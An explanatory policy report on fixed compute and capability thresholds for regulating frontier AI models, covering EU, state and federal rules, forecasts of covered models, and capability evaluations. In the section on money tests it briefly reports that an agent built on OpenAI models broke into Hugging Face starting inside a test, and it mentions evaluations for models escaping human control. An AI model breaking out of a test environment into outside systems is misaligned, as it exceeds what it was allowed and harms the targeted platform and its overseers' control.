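# Fixed capability thresholds for frontier AI models, and continuous statistical attestation as an alternative

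## How laws and companies decide which models count as frontier

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change as new ones are released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples from March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Governments want to place extra duties on the companies that build such models, because a very capable general-purpose system might help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, or might escape its developer's control. Companies need to know whether these duties apply to them, and most lawmakers have set the threshold at a fixed amount of computing, which has stayed the same as models have advanced.

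The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, defines frontier models without a numerical threshold. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if the model outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model*. This definition stays current without being revised, but a company cannot tell from its own records whether its model qualifies, because that depends on what its rivals released a year earlier. Several companies also set their own capability thresholds, which describe abilities at which they promise extra safeguards.

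### Parameters, compute, benchmarks and evaluations

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For example, a tiny model might predict the rent of a flat by multiplying the floor area by one number and adding another. Those two numbers are its parameters, and training adjusts them until the predictions come close to known rents. A language model is trained in a similar way but has far more parameters. The "32B" in the name of Alibaba's QwQ-32B means that it has 32 billion. A model's size is its number of parameters. *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 US House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, even defines an AI model as its set of parameter values.

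Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying 3.1 by 2.7 is one such operation. The laws set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. A chip that sustained a million billion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips working together would need about four months.

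A model's training compute depends on both its size and the amount of text it trains on. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate training compute. They multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. A model half that size needs the same compute if its developer trains it on twice as much text.

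A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Suppose someone collects 200 programs, each with one known security flaw, and scores a model by the share of flaws it finds. A model that finds 150 scores 75%.

Capability evaluation is the wider work of testing whether a model can do a particular thing. It may use benchmarks, expert probing or trials with people. For example, an evaluator might give two groups without biology training the same laboratory-planning exercise, let one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. According to Rijo, developers run evaluations to learn whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or can act autonomously beyond human control.

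### Four kinds of threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier-model bill. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a fixed value, and give more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. They sort thresholds by what the quantity describes.

A developer-level threshold is based on a property of the company, such as its headcount. US workplace-safety rules, for example, exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. A cost-level threshold is based on what went into the model, such as training compute or money. SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million of training cost. A model-level threshold is based on a property of the finished model, such as its score at finding software vulnerabilities. US law similarly limits lead in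 children's products to 100 parts per million and requires laboratory testing. An impact-level threshold is based on reach. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt small companies, and one that wants to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability has reason to look at test results for that ability. Timing also limits which measure a rule can use. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can measure test scores only once the model exists and count users only after release. A rule about how to handle training data therefore cannot sensibly depend on the number of users, because training is over by the time anyone knows that number.

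All four kinds of threshold share a defect, which the California report describes this way: "Most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries." If one model used 0.99 × 10^26 operations and another used 1.01 × 10^26, they differ by about 2%. No one would expect that difference to separate a safe model from a dangerous one, yet a law with its threshold at 10^26 puts all its duties on the second developer and none on the first. Thresholds are also proxies, and they favour what can be counted even where the risk itself is hard to quantify. Neither defect is unique to AI. American banking law, for example, treats a bank with $250 billion in assets as systemically important, though a bank slightly below that differs little from it. In AI, however, the relation between the measured quantity and the risk can change unusually fast.

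### The rules as they stood in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act refers to general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is inferior to the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below this threshold. Annex XIII lists criteria for doing so, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost and energy of training, benchmark results, and reach (for example, 10,000 registered business users).

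California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 operations. According to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, that total includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A foundation model above this threshold qualifies regardless of its capabilities. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from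 its internal use of its models.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act added a $100 million floor on computing cost and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a large one. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Illinois matched that language in SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three state laws as enacted.

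Congress has passed no comparable law, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It adopts the 10^26-operation threshold and would require the very largest developers to hire licensed independent verifiers. The sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of state laws the bill was meant to override. Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a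 Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Two more proposals have appeared since October, and both put far more weight on testing than the state laws do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require advanced models to be approved before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft; its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

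Other proposals use different criteria. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* summarises a disclosure bill with four alternative triggers, while Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) covers the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses only a financial threshold. Landes' *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause development above a compute threshold. Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the coverage test from the underlying policy framework.

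| Rule | What brings a model or developer under it | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the developer may rebut; the Commission may designate others under Annex XIII | In force | AI Act; Center for Data Innovation; Bommasani and colleagues |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | National Law Review |
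| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations; same $500 million revenue test | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Rijo |
| Illinois SB 315 | Definition matching California's | Enacted | Center for Data Innovation; AEI |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | More than 10^26 operations. "Large" developer: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Not passed; Trahan has revised it | U.S. House of Representatives; Hashim and colleagues |
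| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Any one of: performance that could pose serious risks; over 10 million monthly users; over 10 million monthly downloads; more than 10^26 operations | Proposed | LegisLetter |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Over $100 million in training compute at US cloud prices, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | In committee | Broadband Breakfast |
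| Sanders and Casar bills (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | More than 10^25 operations | In committee | Landes |
| Anthropic's framework | Very large models, plus over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Draft bill shared privately | Baker Botts |

Most of these rules use a compute threshold to decide which models count as frontier, and a revenue or spending threshold to decide which developers carry the heavy duties. H.R. 8094 is the exception, since a model counts if it meets any one of the bill's cost, model or impact thresholds.

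The money tests also have gaps. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the Kill Switch Act uses the previous year's earnings, so every new system starts out uncovered, and he considers the first day the most dangerous. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, so as worded it would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast, that breach involved a model OpenAI had not released and began inside a test.

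### Where 10^26 came from, and how a line goes stale

The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the first model to cross the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out the next month. California then wrote the threshold into law, and New York and Illinois followed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants a definition based on capability, sees no strong technical basis for the number, but it had a practical advantage in 2023 because it was just above the level of every model on the market. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP did not stay above existing models for long. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above that level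 by June 2025, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023.

A threshold is out of date when it covers models it was not meant to cover, misses models it was meant to cover, or relies on a test that no longer distinguishes between models. Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though lawmakers meant to cover only a handful. A threshold can miss a model when a developer distils a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability but stays far below the threshold. A test no longer distinguishes between models when, for example, every leading system scores above 95% on a benchmark with a pass mark of 80%.

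These faults need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. Raising the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would exempt many ordinary models, but also any dangerous model whose developer had found a way to build it with less compute. The laws differ in what they let officials adjust, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let them raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Changing the threshold also won't fix a saturated benchmark, which needs harder tasks.

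### Four answers

Some would keep a compute threshold, arguing that a number a company can calculate before training is useful despite its errors, at least as an easy first filter. Others would judge models by tested capabilities, since the danger lies in what a model can do and training compute is only an indicator of that. A third group would certify capability statistically and continuously, so that each result has a stated margin of error and stops being valid when the system changes. A fourth group would not base regulation on behavioural tests at all, because a test records what a model did under particular conditions and may reveal little about what it could do under others.

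Much of the disagreement is about facts. A compute threshold is useful only if compute continues to predict capability. Capability thresholds depend on whether a standard test can bring out what a model can really do, and whether the result remains accurate after release. Other open questions are whether capabilities emerge gradually or in jumps, and how many trials it takes to measure one reliably.

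The third answer below, "continuous statistical attestation", is a label for a combination of proposals. It is not an established term, and no single known proposal contains the whole combination. An attestation is a signed, checkable statement that an identified system gave a stated result under a stated protocol on a stated date. It is statistical because it reports capability as a range, such as an interval for the share of tasks a system completes, with a confidence level. It is continuous because an update or a new tool ends its validity until someone repeats the test. Some of these ideas have already reached Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework calls for continuous testing and independent audits, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports, and the July FRONTIER Act would require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a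 substantially modified frontier model. The statistical methods come from a separate research literature.

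## The case for keeping a fixed compute line

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree with their critics that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But regulators can't test every model, and they think compute is the best cheap way available to choose which ones to test. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the government, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess the risks. The results help determine which safeguards the model needs. The scheme also allows a law to require precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

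Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that the largest models are the ones to test. Its concern is abilities that no model has yet but one may soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. The most capable language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so such an ability would probably appear first in a model larger than any before it. The essay proposes a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected of GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it, and if they found nothing dangerous, the government could raise the threshold for the next generation.

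A filter like this can make two errors. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer pays for tests that show it is harmless. The more serious error is a dangerous model staying below the threshold, because then nobody has to test it. The filter argument therefore depends on dangerous general-purpose models being among the largest, and it weakens as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Defenders already accept an exception for specialised models, since a biology model can be dangerous with very little compute. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

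The Sanders and Casar bills would pause development above 10^25 operations, based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler's reasoning supports a duty to test above that threshold, but gives little support to a pause.

### Counting the operations

Developers can count training compute using the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens, or they can calculate it from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, explains the hardware method. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, usually between 20% and 60%. For example, 25,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

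The hardware and parameter methods rely on different records, so a regulator can check one against the other. Cloud companies also bill by chip-hours, which gives outsiders a third source. The rule of thumb is fairly accurate even for complicated training runs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% below a detailed calculation. But when some of the inputs are guesses, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. That equals six months of growth, since the compute behind the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. A developer near the threshold therefore has some room to choose the estimate that suits it.

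Outright cheating would be harder. A company would have to hide a cluster of thousands of chips, or train with less compute and usually get a weaker model. Transformer doubts that any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

What belongs in the total is more open to dispute, and the law has to settle it before compute is an objective number. Suppose a company trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into one system that uses only some of them for each piece of text. The system took 10^26 operations if a regulator adds up the models, and 10^25 if it counts only the largest. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest because it is simpler, but admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Defenders also disagree about whether to count later rounds of training. Heim and Koessler would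 leave them out, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute of the main run. Erben and colleagues would include them, as the European and Californian laws do.

Compute thresholds also spare small developers, because large training runs are expensive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, cites Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million. A company that can pay for such a run can probably pay for safety tests. Transformer argues that without a threshold, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, which would be "a death knell for many startups". This is a good objection to a law that requires tests of every model, but a weaker one to a law that exempts small companies directly, as California does for its heaviest duties. A fixed threshold also protects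 small developers less over time, because the price of 10^26 operations keeps falling.

### Knowing in advance whether the law applies

Compute thresholds also make it clearer which models a rule covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that when a definition is vague, a company may pay for compliance it doesn't need or break the law without meaning to. With a compute threshold, a developer can tell from its own plans whether its model is covered. Erben and colleagues estimate that the developer would be reasonably sure one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The AI Act relies on this advance knowledge by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold.

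A fixed compute line is most useful for duties that apply during training. Suppose a law requires developers of dangerous models to protect the parameters from theft. If the law covers models based on compute, a developer can secure its computers before training starts. With a threshold based on test scores, the developer would learn of the duty only after months in which someone could have copied the partly trained model.

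A definition clear enough to plan around can go out of date. Statutes are hard to change and hard to challenge in court, while regulations, which agencies write under powers given by statute, are easier to update but also easier to challenge. A legislature can therefore describe the models it is worried about in a statute and let an agency set the compute threshold. Biden's order similarly described models that could pose serious risks to security, set 10^26 operations as a temporary test, and told the Commerce Department to write a permanent test and keep it up to date.

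The drafts of SB 1047 show that it matters which part of the definition of a covered model an agency controls. The May 2024 version also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have covered more models as training became more efficient. The final version dropped this test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

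In the United States, leaving the definition to an agency has also become riskier. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Institute for Law & AI's paper illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because the statute was unclear and its reading was reasonable. A court today would decide for itself which definition fitted the statute better. If Congress wants an agency to update the meaning of "frontier model", it should therefore say so explicitly. Even then, permission to change the compute number might not let the agency replace compute with another measure, which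 it would need to do if compute stopped predicting capability.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. The number of models trained with more than 10^23 operations rose from two in 2017 to more than 200 by the mid-2020s, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds now in law. They projected how much compute developers will use for training each year and divided it among models of different sizes using the pattern of earlier years. By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Both ranges are 90% intervals, so each count has a 90% chance of falling within its range if the forecasting model is right. They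 also expect each year to add more models than the year before. Epoch AI's separate projection for 10^26 is similar.

Forecasts like these depend heavily on their assumptions. Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, and got a range of 25 to 2,007. A regulator couldn't decide how many evaluators to hire from a range that wide. Still, all these forecasts show the number of models rising, and a rule meant for a handful of models would work quite differently with a hundred.

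Defenders' first reply is that a company with many covered models can reuse its staff and procedures, so the number of companies is a better guide to the burden than the number of models. The 33 models in Epoch AI's count came from only 12 developers. This eases the concern about costs to industry, but the regulator still has a growing number of models to examine.

The second reply is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend moving the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They aim to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But if the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will grow tenfold in about 20 months, so one increase would not help for long.

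There is also an argument for lowering the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that improvements after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. To catch every model that could reach the level of a 10^26-operation model after such improvements, a legislature would have to set the threshold between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations. That would again cover most of the models that Erben and colleagues want to remove.

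### A threshold tied to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run so far and covers every model within a set distance of it. They try distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, which cover models trained with at least about a third, a tenth or a thirtieth of the record compute. At one order of magnitude, their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028. The count stays steady because the threshold rises along with the compute used for models just behind the leader.

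Suppose the largest training run so far used 4 × 10^26 operations and the record grows fourfold each year. A company has a model trained with 10^26 operations and never changes it.

| Distance from the largest run | Threshold in year 1 | Threshold in year 2 | Threshold in year 3 | Years in which the rule covers the 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | None |
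| 1 order of magnitude | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 | Year 1 |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Years 1 and 2 |

If the model could help someone make a weapon in year 1, it can still do so in year 3, but by then none of the three rules applies to it. At fourfold annual growth, even a model that sets the record on release leaves the narrowest band after about 10 months, the middle one after 20 and the widest after 30.

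Whether this is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues distinguish two aims. A moving threshold suits the first, which is to examine each new generation of models and learn what is coming, because the regulator has already seen the older models and can turn to the next. It fails at the second, which is to keep safeguards on every model with a given dangerous ability, because the threshold rises while better training methods let later developers reach the same ability with less compute. A legislature could keep the duties in force for models already covered, but the number of covered models would then build up again, and a new model with the same compute and abilities as an older one would escape rules that still applied to the older one.

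Erben and colleagues have other concerns about tying the threshold to the largest run. Developers would find it harder to plan, and leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run. A company that announced a run ten times larger than the previous record would raise the threshold tenfold for everyone, and might exempt its own older models. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which many companies keep secret. A moving threshold would therefore lose much of the legal predictability that made compute attractive.

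### The record of updating

A fixed threshold would not need to move automatically if officials revised it often enough, but earlier American export controls on supercomputers suggest that this is hard. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Operations per second eventually stopped being a useful measure, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years.

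The European Union should have an easier time. Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes. It can do so without a new statute, through a delegated act, which is a measure adopted under powers in an existing law. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the number twice a year.

The Commission has been much slower than that. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still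 had not committed to an update by April 2026. Its powers to enforce the rules would begin that August. At fourfold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs would have more than doubled between the two reports. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

California's review process has not yet produced a result. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definition of a frontier model every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, the department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler recommend compute for largely the same qualities, so the department may well recommend a new compute number rather than a different kind of test. The legislature would have to pass any change. New York and Illinois use the same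 definition and would have to amend their own laws to match.

Federal agencies can usually act faster than Congress, but they still take between several months and several years to propose a rule, take public comments and publish the final version. White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. Congress can set deadlines or shorten the comment period, and agencies can skip some steps in urgent cases. Some people have proposed avoiding the delay by adjusting compute for progress in training methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The law might then refer to 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency". But there is no agreed way to calculate this adjustment, and any method would have to start by choosing a test of what models can do.

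## The case for judging models by tested capabilities

Adjusting a compute threshold to account for better training methods requires testing what models can do. Supporters of capability thresholds would instead use those tests directly to determine which models a law covers. Two models that can help someone make a weapon equally well are equally dangerous, regardless of how much computing went into each.

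The Center for Data Innovation argues that compute thresholds can put such a pair of models under different rules. Besides distilling a large model, a developer can prune it (remove parameters that contribute little) or quantize it (store each parameter less precisely) and keep much of its ability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much of their computing while people use them, which isn't counted in training compute. The think tank wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, write a definition based on the capabilities that create catastrophic risk and update it regularly. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* accepts compute as a workable proxy but calls for definitions that change over time and focus on capability.

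Capability is also a middle ground between compute and risk as a measure for regulators. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), capability thresholds are more directly linked to possible hazards than compute is, and companies can currently measure capability more easily than they can quantify risk. The brief also warns that capability alone may not reflect how people will use a system after release. For example, a model that can find software flaws does more harm when a criminal uses it than when a hospital's security team does.

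### Comparing a model with its rivals or with a danger

Some capability definitions compare models with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's definition uses a 12-month comparison. The definition in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models.

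Relative definitions like these have the same weakness as a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run. A model can drop out of the category once newer models surpass it, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

A fixed capability threshold would still cover that model and every later model with the same dangerous ability. The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities but cover only a few models. A definition can do both while a dangerous ability is rare. Once the ability becomes common, a legislature has to choose between regulating many models and exempting some dangerous ones. If danger is the reason for the rule, regulating many models is more consistent, but it leads to the same growing caseload that critics of compute thresholds object to.

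### From a threat to a decision

The leading companies use fixed capability thresholds in their safety policies, which include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company describes abilities it considers dangerous, tests new models for them and specifies the safeguards needed for models that have them. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

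Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a company gets from a description like this to a decision. The threat was that a model might significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic couldn't test this directly, because asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical. The model's system card describes the proxy tasks Anthropic used instead. Some tested the model's knowledge of virology, and another tested whether it could design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening.

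Anthropic also ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Claude group 63%, about two and a half times as high.

To interpret that ratio, Anthropic assumed that the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to the score on a written plan. On that assumption, it judged that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk and that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's ratio was slightly below 2.8, but each group's average score had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been on either side of 2.8.

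Based on all the tests, Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, which it had ruled out for earlier models. It applied stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's parameters, but said it had not established that the model was over the threshold. The trial informed this decision but did not settle it, because a good written plan doesn't show that its author could do the laboratory work, and a poor one might still contain the one step that a more skilled person was missing.

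Anthropic also wrote the threshold, chose the tests and made the decision itself. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A company can change a voluntary threshold when complying would hurt it most, which is one reason to want a government to set the threshold.

### The classified American benchmark

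The US government adopted a capability threshold in June 2026. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, decides which models are above it after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order contains no compute threshold and no test for biology. A model that could help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore not qualify.

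Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They also help the government choose which partners get early access. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

Unlike with a compute threshold, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model will be designated. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises companies whose models have significant cyber abilities to expect to ask the government. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that participating companies will learn their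 own scores, though staff without security clearance may not. The order gives developers no way to appeal a designation, and its general provisions state that it creates no legal rights enforceable against the government.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but the White House chose not to publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is unclassified but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risk", and that it does not clearly define either term. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

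The reported exclusion of open models doesn't fit a rule based on capability. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so a government has fewer ways to limit misuse after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Some in the industry also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

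There are good reasons to keep parts of the test secret. Hickok accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data, where a model could learn the answers. Neither reason requires hiding who has to take the test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with classified assessment methods. She suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A screen based on compute would be close to the filter that Heim and Koessler defend.

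Supporters see the order as an advance on compute thresholds despite these gaps. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark for dangerous capability a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order provided. Whether it is sturdier depends on how well the benchmark measures capability, which outsiders cannot check.

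Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Both events came before the agencies had finished the framework, so we can learn little from them about how the benchmark works. But developers can see from them what officials might do if a company declines to cooperate.

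European law gives a developer clearer ways to respond. The criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold are public, and the European Commission has indicated in preliminary guidance that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, a developer with new, detailed and objective reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, though that is a long wait in this industry. The Commission must also publish and maintain a current list of models with systemic risk.

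### How tests go out of date

Whoever runs the tests will need to replace them often. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

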